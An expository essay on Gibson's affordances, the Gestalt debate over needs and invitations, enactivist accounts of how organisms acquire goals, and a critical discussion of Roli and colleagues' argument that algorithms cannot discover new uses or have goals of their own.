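# Affordances and Embodied Goals: How Living Things Find What They Can Do and Decide What to Want

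## What affordances and goals are

An affordance is an action that the environment makes possible for an organism with a given body and skills. A pond affords drinking to a deer and walking to a pond skater. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the term in the 1960s as part of a theory of how animals perceive, and designers, roboticists and philosophers have since taken it up. Affordances explain only part of behaviour, since they describe what an animal could do. Why it does one of those things rather than another is a question about needs, habits and goals, which psychologists were already debating a generation before Gibson coined the term. The question now matters outside psychology too, because some theorists argue that today's learning machines lack the kind of goal that arises from a living body.

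A tree stump beside a mountain path is solid, flat on top and about as high as an adult's knee. Three people come to it: a hiker who has been walking for six hours, another who left the car park ten minutes ago, and a small child.

### Gibson's definition

In his 1966 book *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems*, Gibson offered the word "affordances" as a substitute for "values", which he thought carried too much old philosophical meaning. He used it to mean "what things furnish, for good or ill". The passage describes how children learn which things they can handle, which hurt, which are good to eat and which fit inside other things. Gibson added that what a thing affords depends on its properties, which makes it sound as if the affordance belonged to the thing.

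In 1979 Gibson defined affordances more carefully. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, he described them as what the environment offers the animal, and insisted that the word refers to environment and animal together. In his example, a surface affords support if it is horizontal, flat, extended and rigid, and it also affords sitting if it is knee-high. Its colour and texture make no difference. A physicist could measure all the relevant properties, but to tell whether an animal can sit on the surface, someone must compare its extent with the animal's size, its rigidity with the animal's weight, and its height with the animal's legs.

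The stump meets the recipe for both hikers. For the child it comes up to the chest, so it affords leaning on and perhaps climbing, but she can't just sit down on it. The wood is the same in all three cases, which is why nobody could read the affordance off the stump alone. (Experimenters later turned this into measurements, with stair height as a fraction of leg length.)

People can be wrong about what an object affords, so what it affords can't depend only on how they see it. If the stump is rotten inside, the tired hiker may see a seat, sit down and fall through. Gibson gave the example of an adult who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. He also described the opposite mistake, from experiments by Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk in which a sturdy sheet of glass covered a drop. The glass would have held a crawling infant, yet many infants patted it and would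 not crawl onto it.

People and animals can also miss an affordance. Wolfgang Köhler, who studied problem-solving in apes, described a caged chimpanzee that failed to reach a banana, then suddenly turned, grabbed a stick behind it and raked the fruit in. Köhler's school explained this as a reorganisation of the animal's experience. Gibson thought the chimpanzee had noticed that the stick was thin enough to grasp and long enough to reach with, which had been true all along. He wrote that acts of picking up and reaching "reveal certain facts about objects; they do not create them".

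In his best-known formula, from the 1979 chapter, Gibson wrote that affordances are neither objective nor subjective, or are "both if you like". Readers have rightly found this slippery, but it is easiest to understand as a claim about relations. Whether a shelf is within reach depends on both the shelf and the person, and nobody thinks reach is imaginary for that reason.

Gibson also claimed that light reaching the eye carries enough information for animals to perceive affordances directly, without inference. Many psychologists who use the term "affordance" reject this claim, and the definition doesn't depend on it.

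### The quarrel over the postbox

Gibson got the idea of affordances from two Gestalt psychologists he disagreed with, Kurt Lewin and Kurt Koffka, who was his colleague at Smith College in the 1930s. Gestalt psychologists held that people perceive organised wholes and don't assemble them from separate sensations. Koffka and Lewin both thought that objects have a pull that comes and goes with the observer's needs. Kiverstein, van Dijk and Rietveld (2019) retell Koffka's examples in *The field and landscape of affordances*. Someone with an important letter to post may break off a conversation and cross the street to a letter box that would otherwise not interest her. A beefsteak looks delicious to a hungry meat-eater, who loses interest in it after dinner.

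Lewin called this pull *Aufforderungscharakter*, which translators render as "invitation character" or "valence". Brown, an American who had worked in the Berlin laboratory, called it "stimulating character" in his 1929 survey, *The Methods of Kurt Lewin in the Psychology of Action and Affection*, and explained the reasoning behind it. A man decides to post a letter, posts it on the way to the office, and passes the same postbox ten more times that day without thinking of the letter. If an association between the box and posting had caused the act, the act should have strengthened the association and made him more inclined to post things on the second pass, but it doesn't. Lewin proposed that writing the letter creates a tension, which posting it discharges. Giving the letter to a friend discharges the tension just as well, even though the friend doesn't resemble a postbox. Similarly, a child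 who has eaten all the chocolate she can feels no pull from ten more pieces and may even find them repellent.

These are mostly everyday cases, chosen by someone who already believed the theory, though there was some laboratory work behind them. Brown cites experiments by Ovsiankina, who interrupted people partway through a task and found that they went back to it. This is decent evidence that an unfinished intention persists, but weaker evidence about the pull of objects, since people might resume a task for many reasons.

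On this view, the stump has a character for the tired hiker that it lacks for the rested one. Gibson adopted the idea but changed one thing: "The affordance of something does not change as the need of the observer changes." The rested hiker could sit on the stump as easily as the tired one. Gibson said the same of the postbox, which affords letter-mailing to a letter-writing human in a community with a postal system, whether or not that person has a letter to mail. He wanted to describe a single postbox, and his main objection was that Koffka seemed to have two, a physical one made of metal and an experienced one that invited people to mail letters.

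Kiverstein and colleagues think Koffka deserves a kinder reading than Gibson gave him. Koffka did distinguish a "geographical" environment from a "behavioural" one, but the behavioural environment can be understood as the geographical one as it appears to somebody. In his own example, a rider crosses the frozen, snow-covered Lake of Constance believing it is solid ground, and drops dead of shock when he learns what he has ridden over. The lake and the ground he thought he was crossing are the same place. On this reading, Gibson and Koffka hardly differ about the facts. Both accepted that the postbox is there for everyone but attracts only some people some of the time. They disagreed about which of these a theory should name and explain.

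Gibson's theory is about affordances, which stay the same when the observer's needs change. He called the pull an object has on someone who needs it a "temporary special attraction", said it was not surprising, and did not pursue it. That may be acceptable in a theory of perception, but it leaves out the main thing an account of behaviour has to explain, which is why an animal acts on one affordance and not another. A tree stump affords two passing hikers sitting, standing on, resting a rucksack on and carving initials into, all at once, and these affordances don't explain why one hiker stops and the other doesn't. Affordances on their own don't supply goals. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of a restaurant, where the food on a stranger's plate is as edible as the food on one's own, yet diners mostly leave it alone.

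An affordance becomes an invitation when a need, a habit or an interest makes it draw the organism to act. The stump affords sitting to both hikers but invites only the tired one. Kiverstein and colleagues call all the affordances open to a way of life the "landscape", and the ones that matter to an individual at a given moment the "field". A football trainer on the touchline may spot a gap between defenders that the striker has missed. The gap is already in the landscape, so it makes sense for the trainer to shout.

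Even an invitation is not yet a goal. The tired hiker may feel strongly drawn to the stump but keep walking because she wants to reach the hut before dark.

### Rival definitions, and the umwelt

Gibson never quite settled what sort of thing an affordance is, and his successors disagreed about it. Michael Turvey and colleagues proposed in 1981 that affordances are dispositions of objects, like the fragility of glass, each paired with a matching ability in an animal. A stump has the disposition to be sat on, and sitting happens when an animal able to sit meets the stump. This became the standard view, and most experimental work rests on it. Anthony Chemero argued in 2003 that an affordance is a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its environment, rather than a property of either. Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein (2014) kept the relation but replaced the individual's abilities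 with those available in a "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase for the regular ways of acting that people in a shared practice have.

The differences show up in odd cases. If every hiker vanished, the stump would keep its disposition, just as glass stays fragile on a shelf, whereas a relation would seem to have lost one of the two things it relates. Gibson leans towards permanence here, since he thought the environment might offer ways of living that no animal has yet taken up. But he also noticed that sitting, as opposed to squatting or kneeling, is a habit of some cultures, and his postbox example depends on a postal system. Both points support Rietveld and Kiverstein. A drawback of their version is that the stump affords sitting within the human form of life, which includes the small child who can't sit on it. Anyone who wants to measure what a particular body can do needs the narrower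 sense, relative to that body and its skills.

Designers use "affordance" in yet another sense. Donald Norman introduced the word to design in 1988 to mean the actions that a user readily perceives, which is why people say that a button "has good affordance". In Gibson's sense, a button affords pressing even if it is hidden.

An older, related term is *Umwelt*, German for "surrounding world", which the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used for the world as one species perceives it. A woodpecker that lands on the stump may detect grubs under the bark where the hiker detects a seat, so their umwelten differ although they are looking at the same piece of wood. An animal's affordances include ones it overlooks, whereas its umwelt contains only what it can perceive, and can include mistakes. Gibson distrusted the idea because it easily leads to imagining a private world for each species. He pointed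 out that an animal can't live without its surroundings, whereas the surroundings would still be there without the animal. That is a good warning against one use of the term, but it is still true that senses differ between species and that an animal cannot act on what it cannot detect. Some recent writers, including Chemero, use the word more narrowly for the environment of a single animal with its own skills and present needs, which brings it close to the field of invitations.

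### Four things called a goal

A goal, in the ordinary sense, is an outcome that an organism or system acts to bring about. Writers on this subject use the word for at least four things, and arguments about whether animals or machines "have goals" go wrong when someone switches from one meaning to another without saying so.

A *set point* is the value near which some mechanism holds a variable. The hiker's temperature stays close to 37 degrees because she sweats on the climb and shivers at the top. A thermostat does the same for a room. Both processes need only something that registers a deviation and something that reduces it, not a picture of the result. Lewin's tensions were psychological, and he left open whether they had any bodily counterpart. They should therefore not be read as physiological, even though Brown describes genuine needs in similar terms, as upsets in the organism's equilibrium,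 and behaviour as a return to balance. The further claim that goals originate in staying alive is contested.

The hut is different because the hiker can think of it while it is out of sight, prefers being there to being here, and chooses her steps accordingly. Being there is an outcome she *represents and values*, which is what most people mean by a goal. It may never come about. She can weigh it against other outcomes, which is how she gets past the stump. Lewin called intentions like this derived needs and held that each is built on some genuine need. That is a strong claim, and play is an obvious place to test it.

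A *reward function* is the rule that scores outcomes for a learning system, and the designers usually write it. Suppose engineers train a walking robot on the same mountain and give it a point for every metre it climbs. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The engineers may want the robot to reach the summit, but it can also score points by walking up and down one slope. So the designers' purpose, the scoring rule and whatever the trained robot steers towards can all differ. Showing that they coincide requires evidence, and showing that the robot represents any of them requires further evidence.

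A goal can also be a *purpose that an observer reads into behaviour*. Someone across the valley who sees the hiker turn off the path towards the stump may say that she wants to sit down, but perhaps she wants to tie her lace. Brown reports Lewin's warning that acts which look alike may have different causes, and that acts which look different may share one. An embarrassed child, for example, may blush and go quiet, or turn loud and assertive. For the same reason, psychologists have disagreed about how to interpret the behaviour of rats. Edward Tolman argued in 1932 that a rat in a maze learns what leads to what, expects food at the end, and behaves purposively. Gibson answered that talk of prediction "dignifies the rat undeservedly", because the rat need only have detected a regularity that the experimenter had built into the maze.

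Observers usually speak of purpose when they see someone keep trying different ways to reach the same outcome. In one of Brown's examples, a child spots chocolate on a high table, reaches for it and fails, tries to get her mother's attention and fails again, and finally drags a chair across the room. She seems to have a goal, but Lewin explained the whole sequence by a tension, an attraction and some obstacles, without supposing that she pictured the outcome. To find out whether she does picture it, an experimenter would have to change how much she values the outcome, without changing her surroundings, and see whether she still goes for the chair.

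### Internal and external signals

One hiker finds the stump inviting and the other finds it dull partly because of *internal signals*, which are information about the hiker's own body, such as hunger, thirst, temperature, fatigue or pain. *External signals* are information from the surroundings, such as the sight of the stump, a companion who sits down, or a painted mark that the hiker has learned to connect with a spring. They include cues that an animal connects with food or danger only because it has encountered them together before.

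Brown gives the clearest example of the two working together. A starving man catches sight of a loaf, quickens his steps, seizes it and eats. On Lewin's account, the energy for this can't come from the bread, because bread has no such effect on a man who has just eaten. But the starving man would not have quickened his steps without the bread. Hunger also widens the range of things he will eat to include some that would normally repel him. Seeing an object can also start the wanting, as it did for the child who was absorbed in her play until she saw the chocolate. And according to Lewin, the circumstances in which someone first satisfies a need tend to keep a special attraction afterwards, so a hiker who once rested on this stump may slow down for it next time even if her legs aren't very tired.

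An internal signal is also distinct from the need it indicates. A need is a bodily condition that the organism must correct to stay alive and well, such as a lack of water. The hiker can be short of water for some time before she feels thirsty. Gibson noted a similar gap in the environment, where how pleasant something is to eat doesn't necessarily match its effect on the body. Some delicious berries, for example, are poisonous. An animal that acts on its signals will therefore usually meet its needs, but not always.

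## Theory: goals that come from staying alive

A hiker who is short of water must get more or die, and nobody had to assign her that goal. Some biologists and philosophers think that all goals begin this way. A living thing's parts wear out, and it lasts only as long as it keeps replacing them, so some outcomes are good for it and others bad even when nobody is there to judge. The idea goes back to Aristotle and Kant. Its modern form draws heavily on the work of two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the early 1970s introduced the word *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-making", for the way a living cell keeps remaking itself. The philosophers and cognitive scientists who build on their work usually call themselves enactivists.

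The theory has been applied to bacteria, which don't picture anything, so a "goal" here is just a condition that an organism must meet to go on existing. It is much harder to say whether something like the hiker's wish to reach the hut can grow out of such a condition.

### How a cell keeps itself going

A bacterium takes in nutrients such as sugar, and its enzymes break them down and build new molecules from the pieces. Some of these molecules become membrane, which keeps the contents of the cell close enough together to react. Others become new enzymes. The network of reactions thus produces both the molecules that carry it out and the boundary between the cell and its surroundings. Autopoiesis is usually defined by these two features. A candle flame or a hurricane also keeps itself going for a while by drawing on its surroundings, but neither makes its own parts, so Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues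 (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, don't count them as organised in the way living things are.

Jaeger and colleagues describe this organisation more exactly by separating processes from constraints. A process is a flow of matter and energy, such as the breakdown of sugar. A constraint channels a process without being changed by it. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and comes out unaltered. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) gives another example, the network of blood vessels that directs oxygen and nutrients around an animal's body.

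Constraints don't last forever, though. An enzyme survives each reaction, but it eventually breaks down and the cell has to build another, using other enzymes that also break down. In *organizational closure*, each constraint depends on others in the same system for its upkeep and helps to maintain at least one of them. Only the organization is closed. The cell is open to matter and energy, because repairs use energy, and it dies if the supply stops. Closure is a looser standard than a set point, because enzyme levels can vary as long as they stay within the range in which repairs continue.

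It also raises a question about origins, because if every part needs the others, none could have come first. Jaeger and colleagues call this the "starting problem", a term they take from the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr. Present-day cells avoid it by inheriting a working set of parts from a parent cell.

A cell with only closure could repair itself, but it couldn't adjust to changes in the pond. If too much water came in through the membrane, it would burst. Roli and colleagues therefore add a step in which the cell also maintains the processes that control its boundary, such as membrane pumps that move ions against the direction they would otherwise drift. The cell can then respond to its surroundings in a way that depends on its own condition, and Roli and colleagues think this is where things start to matter to it.

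Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, thought that self-production alone was too crude a standard, because it either continues or stops. By that standard, a bacterium in rich broth and one about to run out of food are doing equally well, since both are alive. Segundo-Ortin (2020), in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, explains that this standard has odd consequences. A prey animal's footprint would mean nothing to a predator, because it neither feeds nor kills the predator, and an organism in a tolerable place would have no reason to move to a better one.

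Di Paolo's remedy was *adaptivity*. A system is adaptive if it can detect whether it is heading towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, and can change its behaviour before it reaches them. This lets it tell better states from worse ones while it is still alive.

### What makes sugar good for a bacterium

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. It runs fairly straight for about a second, tumbles on the spot, then sets off in a more or less random direction. When the sugar concentration has been rising over the last few seconds, it tumbles less often, so its runs up the gradient last longer than its runs down. This carries it towards the sugar even though it doesn't steer. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

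The sugar is good for this bacterium because the bacterium can break it down and use the energy to rebuild its parts, including the enzymes that break down the sugar. An organism without the right enzymes could do nothing with it, and a chemist could describe the molecule completely without mentioning food. Like an affordance, the sugar's value depends on the relation between the organism and something in its environment.

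The bacterium can also make mistakes, like the adult who walked into the glass door. Jaeger and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, a sugar gradient doesn't always lead to food. They describe the swimming as a kind of anticipation, since moving this way has usually led to food, but they stress that the bacterium has no intentions or awareness. Its response is a habit that evolved through trial and error over countless generations.

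In *E. coli*, receptors near the surface of the cell detect sugar by responding to the chemical itself, whether or not the cell gets any nourishment from it. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that the species swims towards some chemicals it can't use, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. So the mechanism that makes the bacterium swim towards sugar is separate from the metabolism that makes sugar good for it. A sceptic could reasonably say that self-maintenance explains why sugar is useful but has little to do with the swimming.

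This is why enactivists are interested in chemotaxis that depends on metabolism. In 2010 Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Ezequiel Di Paolo published a computer model of a simple protocell whose metabolism influences its swimming, and showed that this is enough to produce chemotaxis. A cell that worked purely in this way would approach whatever fed it, including a substance none of its ancestors had met, and would stop approaching a sugar it could no longer digest. This is a reply to the sceptic in principle, because the same process both makes sugar good for the cell and guides the cell towards it. Experiments on real bacteria are needed to find out how far they rely on such a mechanism.

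### Three conditions for agency

Theorists of agency often defined it in terms that themselves needed explaining. Pattie Maes, for example, defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment, which leaves open what it takes to have a goal. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde tried to do better by proposing three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency.

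Their first condition is individuality. An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. A desk, a lamp and a computer don't meet this condition, because they make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. The second is interactional asymmetry. The agent must be a source of activity and not merely undergo things. The third is normativity. What the agent does must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the agent itself, as when a bacterium fails to find food. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to follow the law of gravity.

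The second condition gave them the most trouble. They considered saying that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird supplies very little and is still flying somewhere. They also considered looking for statistical signs that the agent's movements cause what follows. But a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the start. In the end they settled on a weaker idea, which they wrote down as follows. Let *S* be the state of the agent, *E* the state of the environment, and *Q* the conditions under which they interact:

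$dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)$

$dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)$

So far the two sides are on equal terms, since each affects the other. A third equation, which holds only for some interval *T*, breaks the symmetry:

$\Delta p = H_T(S)$, where *p* is part of *Q*

This means the agent can sometimes change some conditions of the interaction. The diver pushes off the rock with her legs, and from then on she is in free fall. The environment typically doesn't change the conditions in this way, though Barandiaran and colleagues allow that it can by accident.

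They then applied the conditions to five cases. Gas in a container fails all three, since only the container holds it together. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but the mother is the one acting. Similarly, a cell may benefit when water or sugar drifts through its membrane, but the cell does nothing to cause this. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her own tremors, but they don't follow any norm of hers. Only a bacterium whose metabolism controls its swimming meets all three conditions.

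Barandiaran and colleagues defend the conditions by appealing to how people use words like "action", and by saying that they find it hard to imagine something that meets all three and isn't an agent. This is a normal way to argue for a definition. It can show that two ideas differ, as the tremor shows that being the source of a movement isn't the same as acting, and it can help experimenters decide what to look for. But it can't show that any actual bacterium controls its swimming through its metabolism, and someone with different intuitions could still draw the line elsewhere. They accept this, and call the definition a proposal that they may have to revise because of experiments and models.

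### How goals, actions and affordances change one another

When an organism acts, it changes what it can do next. Bacteria that eat the sugar around them, for example, create a new gradient that leads outwards to the remaining sugar. Denis Walsh, a philosopher of biology, built a theory of evolution around this kind of feedback, and Jaeger and colleagues, including Walsh, describe it as a loop. An organism's goals determine which features of its surroundings matter to it. It selects an action from its repertoire based on what such actions tend to lead to. The action changes the surroundings, or the organism's place in them, which opens some possibilities and closes others. The new situation can then change how much weight each goal has, and an animal that learns may also pick up new goals and actions. The hiker who sits down on a stump to rest may notice a side path that she missed while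 walking, and get up wanting to see where it goes.

Even a bacterium can have conflicting goals. If a toxin is spreading from the same place as the sugar, the bacterium can't swim toward the sugar without also swimming toward the toxin.

Jaeger and colleagues use "affordance" more loosely than Gibson did. For them, an organism's affordances exist only in relation to the goals it might pursue, whereas Gibson kept affordances separate from the pull that needs give them. The loop still works on Gibson's definition because actions, growth and learning can change the affordances themselves, but one of its links is then about that pull, or "invitations", rather than affordances.

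The loop describes animal life well, but it's a rather weak explanation because it doesn't predict which of two conflicting goals an organism will pursue. Its speed also varies greatly between organisms. A person can acquire a new goal in an afternoon, but Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that a bacterium has only a small and inflexible set of goals and actions, so most of the change has to come from evolution.

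### Smoking, hunger strikes and salmon

Many goals have nothing to do with staying alive, and some are bad for it. Segundo-Ortin argues that if people were only biological agents, they would care only about what affects their survival and would never drink or smoke. Since people do both, he concludes that humans, at least, are more than biological agents.

He looks to habits for the rest of the explanation, using an account by Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran. Someone learning to cook a dish has to coordinate her hands with the knife while watching or smelling the onions in the pan. She is clumsy at first, but with practice the separate skills support one another and she is inclined to do it the same way next time. If she stops cooking, the ability fades. A habit is therefore like a cell in that it lasts only as long as its own activity keeps renewing what it depends on. A person's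 habits also support or interfere with one another, and together they make some actions feel natural and others awkward. On this view, a second kind of norm concerns keeping up a way of acting, and it can work against the first. Smoking every day, for example, maintains the habit but harms the smoker.

Social norms may also influence people through their habits. People learn many of their habits from those around them, and Segundo-Ortin suggests that they absorb the community's norms in the process, so that someone who has grown up in the community finds some affordances inviting and leaves others alone. This might explain why diners don't eat from a stranger's plate. He presents this account as a hypothesis, and says that the enactive theory of how people learn such habits still needs development and testing.

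The proposal fits smoking well. It fits art less well, since a painter may rely on many habits and still scrape off a picture precisely because it came too easily. A hunger strike is even harder to explain, because the striker is breaking one of her oldest habits and has probably never done this before. Her community's practices help explain it, since hunger striking is a recognised form of protest and a prisoner who refuses food is acting on norms she shares with other people. But a hunger strike usually takes planning and often a group, and Segundo-Ortin lists long-term planning and group action among the things his approach has yet to explain.

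Extending the theory from cells to habits also raises a worry. The theory started from the fact that a cell dies if it fails to maintain itself, whereas a person who fails to maintain a habit loses only the habit. Barandiaran and colleagues had left room for this extension by allowing that norms can belong to other self-sustaining forms of life, including psychological and cultural ones, and Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, again traces agency from protocells to human autonomy. But the step from cells to habits is an analogy and needs its own evidence, such as signs that people protect their habits when these are threatened.

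Habits can't explain why salmon spawn. A Pacific salmon stops feeding as it returns to fresh water, swims up the river, spawns once and dies. It can't have a habit of doing something it does only once, and no other salmon has taught it a norm. An enactivist could reply that the line of descent continues even though the salmon dies, because the offspring inherit their organisation from the parents. Jaeger and colleagues do count reproduction as part of what a cell must manage if it is to evolve. But the theory was supposed to explain what is good for an individual that might otherwise die, and spawning kills the salmon.

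### The rival account from natural selection

The salmon is an easy case for accounts that derive purposes from natural selection, such as those the philosophers Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan developed in the 1970s and 1980s. On these accounts, which don't rely on closure or autopoiesis, a trait is roughly *for* whatever it did in the past that explains why it is still around. Salmon that wore themselves out swimming upriver left more young than salmon that didn't, so the swimming is for producing young, even though it kills them. Likewise, the receptors of *E. coli* are for finding food because finding food is why the receptors spread.

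Jaeger and colleagues reply that natural selection can't start without organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves. That may well be true, but a prerequisite for selection doesn't necessarily explain where purposes come from. Selection also needs a supply of energy, such as sunlight, which doesn't explain them.

A better reply starts with an imaginary cell that chemists have built from scratch. It has no ancestors, so on the selection account nothing in it has a purpose yet. Still, it would live with sugar and die without it, and it seems odd to deny that sugar is good for it. A defender of the selection account can agree that sugar benefits the cell and deny that the cell has any purpose of getting it. But then she has accepted a kind of good and bad that doesn't come from selection.

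Some of Gibson's followers have also used selection to explain goals. Edward Reed proposed in the 1990s that an animal's intentions emerge from a competition between cycles of perception and action, much as species emerge in evolution. Segundo-Ortin objects that Reed never says what decides the competition, which seems fair. He also objects that selection can't account for nail-biting and smoking, since they are useless or harmful. This objection is less convincing, because selection favours tendencies that helped on average in the past, and a tendency that was useful then can easily lead to smoking now. Smoking is also just as much of a problem for a theory that starts from survival.

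The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Selection explains how the bacterium came to have a mechanism that follows sugar, and self-maintenance explains why sugar matters to this bacterium today. They usually agree, but when they conflict, as they do in the salmon, only selection predicts what the animal will do.

### The thermostat

If holding a set point, as a thermostat does, is enough to have a goal, we don't need a theory about staying alive to explain goals. Roli and colleagues name Daniel McShea as someone who has tried to reduce wanting to this kind of feedback. On this view, a bacterium is more complicated than a thermostat but may not differ from it in any other way.

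Enactivists answer that the thermostat's goal belongs to somebody else. A factory made its parts, its owner chose 20 degrees, and the thermostat is unharmed if the room drops to 5 degrees. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that a living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". A bacterium that fails to find food dies, so it has a standard of success that no observer had to supply. McShea could accept all these differences, say that they settle whose goal it is, and still hold that the thermostat is seeking one, so the disagreement is partly about what the word "goal" means.

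The enactivists also have to say which of these differences matters, so this is about more than a word. A heater could be built so that its control circuit cracks if the room freezes. It would then break if it failed at its job, just as the bacterium would die. Jaeger and colleagues write that a system has no reason to act unless it can perish or at least suffer damage, and this heater can. Yet they wouldn't count it as an agent, since it doesn't make or repair its own circuit. So the risk of destruction can't be enough, and the argument must depend mostly on the claim that organisms produce their own parts.

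This account doesn't rule out machine agents. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions for agency don't mention being alive, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that the kind of organisation they describe isn't restricted to living organisms. A robot that built and repaired its own parts, and behaved in ways that kept this process going, might qualify. Roli and colleagues therefore need a further argument for their claim that no algorithm could ever have goals of its own.

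## Theory: the argument that machines cannot find new uses or set their own goals

Roli and colleagues look for that further argument in how people use tools. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. They think nobody could list all its uses in advance, and that a computer program can find only the uses its programmers have, in effect, listed for it. If both claims are right, no program will ever improvise with a screwdriver as people do, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine about as versatile as a person, can't run on an ordinary computer. They published this in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, but they meant it as a limit in principle that more data and faster chips wouldn't remove.

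The paper really contains two arguments, one about novelty and one about goals, and either could fail without the other.

### The screwdriver and the engine block

Roli and colleagues say that a screwdriver has an "indefinite" number of uses, meaning that the number isn't fixed, not that it is infinite. The uses depend on what people want, what they can do and what other objects are around, and all of these change. For example, people could use a screwdriver to open a paint tin only once paint tins existed.

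The other example is an engine block, the heavy metal casting that holds a car's cylinders. It can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, or a wine rack with bottles in the cylinder bores, and its corners are hard and sharp enough to crack a coconut. Someone who knew only that the block made a good paperweight couldn't work out that it would crack coconuts, because a paperweight only has to be heavy, and some heavy things, such as sandbags, can't crack a coconut.

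Improvised repairs usually combine several properties of this kind. To stop a leak in the ceiling, someone might wrap a cork in a rag soaked in wax, stuff it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape. The repair depends on the cork fitting the hole and the wax keeping water out, not on the cork's earlier use as a bottle stopper.

The argument about novelty then runs as follows:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
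2. Nobody can deduce one use of an object from another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction within a fixed stock of categories and rules, which its designers supply.
4. So an algorithm can't find a use unless those categories and rules already imply it.

Roli and colleagues call a program's fixed set of categories its "ontology". Their example is an automated planner, a program that is given a starting situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. The planner could work out that an engine block opens coconuts if its programmers had told it that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. In their view, learning doesn't help as long as the categories stay the same. A program that keeps updating its estimates of how well engine blocks hold down paper will get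 better at choosing paperweights, but it will never discover that the blocks can open coconuts. They compare a program's world to a box of LEGO bricks, which allows an enormous number of constructions, but only ones determined by how the bricks fit together. Someone with tape and a cutter can use the same bricks to make things that don't depend on how they fit.

The argument about goals has different premises:

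5. To find an affordance, a system must have goals, because its goals determine which properties of an object are relevant.
6. To have goals, a system must have needs.
7. Only something that produces and maintains itself has needs, and an algorithm doesn't do this.
8. So an algorithm has no goals of its own, and finds no affordances.

Roli and colleagues think the lack of goals is at the root of the whole problem. But suppose a program suggests that a hungry person crack a coconut on an engine block, and nobody had thought of this before. This would refute the argument about novelty, even though only the person wants the coconut. Conversely, according to the enactive theory, bacteria have goals of their own, yet they use sugar in much the same ways as their ancestors did. Roli and colleagues suspect that even bacteria can improvise a little, because evolution needed something to build on.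 But that reasoning is mostly about what lineages do over many generations, and is little evidence of what any one bacterium can do.

### A robot with a coconut

The argument is easy to make against a program that receives only typed facts, so Roli and colleagues extend it to robots, which can encounter things that nobody told them about. They accept that robots learn from experience, as when a four-legged robot learns to walk fast by sensing how the ground pushes back on its legs, but they deny that any robot could discover a new use for an object.

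The robot in their example has the goal of opening coconuts. Its only tool is an engine block, which it currently uses as a paperweight, and throwing the coconuts at a wall doesn't work. It moves about at random until it hits the block and detects that the block is hard and sharp. It also detects that it can push the block to the left. They ask how the robot could know that the first discovery matters and the second doesn't. If the solution takes several steps, and nothing visibly improves until the coconut breaks, the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer. They conclude that it could succeed only by "blind luck".

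The robot would find the solution much faster if it could recognise progress. Suppose the solution takes five moves in the right order, and the robot has 100 moves to choose from at each step. There are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible sequences, and trying them all at one per second would take over 300 years. If the robot could tell after each move whether it was right, it would need at most 500 tries, which would take under nine minutes at the same speed.

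People don't open coconuts by blind luck either, because years of dropping, hitting and breaking things have given them a fair idea of what a sharp corner does to a brittle shell. Robots can learn such things too. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) points out that a robot can learn the effects of its actions while it explores what it can do, and that most computational models of affordances in robotics store an action together with its effect. The robot can then use this knowledge to plan. If it had already broken some bottles on the edge of a table, the engine block's hardness and sharpness would be much more informative than the fact that the block slides.

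Roli and colleagues say that a robot could solve the problem only if it had a preprogrammed ontology that allowed the necessary inferences, in which case it wouldn't have discovered anything. But the robot in this example learned that edges break bottles by breaking bottles, not from its programmers. If using that knowledge means the robot hasn't discovered anything, the same should be true of a person who relies on her experience with bottles.

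### Does a program need a list?

In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), Kauffman and Roli put the premise about listing uses in mathematical terms. In set theory, two sets are the same if they have the same members. Since nobody can go through all the uses of a screwdriver and all the uses of an engine block to compare them, Kauffman and Roli concluded that set theory doesn't apply to affordances, meaning that there is no well-defined "set of all uses" for a mathematical theory to start from.

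This may be right, but it doesn't show that a program can't come up with uses nobody has listed. A program could print every possible string of up to 100 letters and spaces. Its output would include "crack the coconut on the corner of the engine block" and every other use that anyone could describe in that much English, whether or not anybody has thought of it. The program would be useless because it couldn't pick out the good ideas from about 10¹⁴³ strings, nearly all of them gibberish. A robot could pick out some of them by trying them and seeing, for example, whether the coconut breaks. Its designers wouldn't have to foresee which method would work.

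Roli and colleagues would say that the strings are only combinations, like LEGO constructions, and so contain no true novelty. But every English sentence is also a combination of existing words, and people still write new ones.

The premise that algorithms work within fixed categories fits a planner better than it fits a neural network. A network that learns from photographs receives the brightness of each pixel, not a list of properties such as "hard" or "has corners". During training it forms internal features that its designers didn't choose and often can't interpret. Roli and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the network still has an ontology, implicit in the design of the algorithm and the training set-up, and that it can detect correlations only between variables that someone else has defined.

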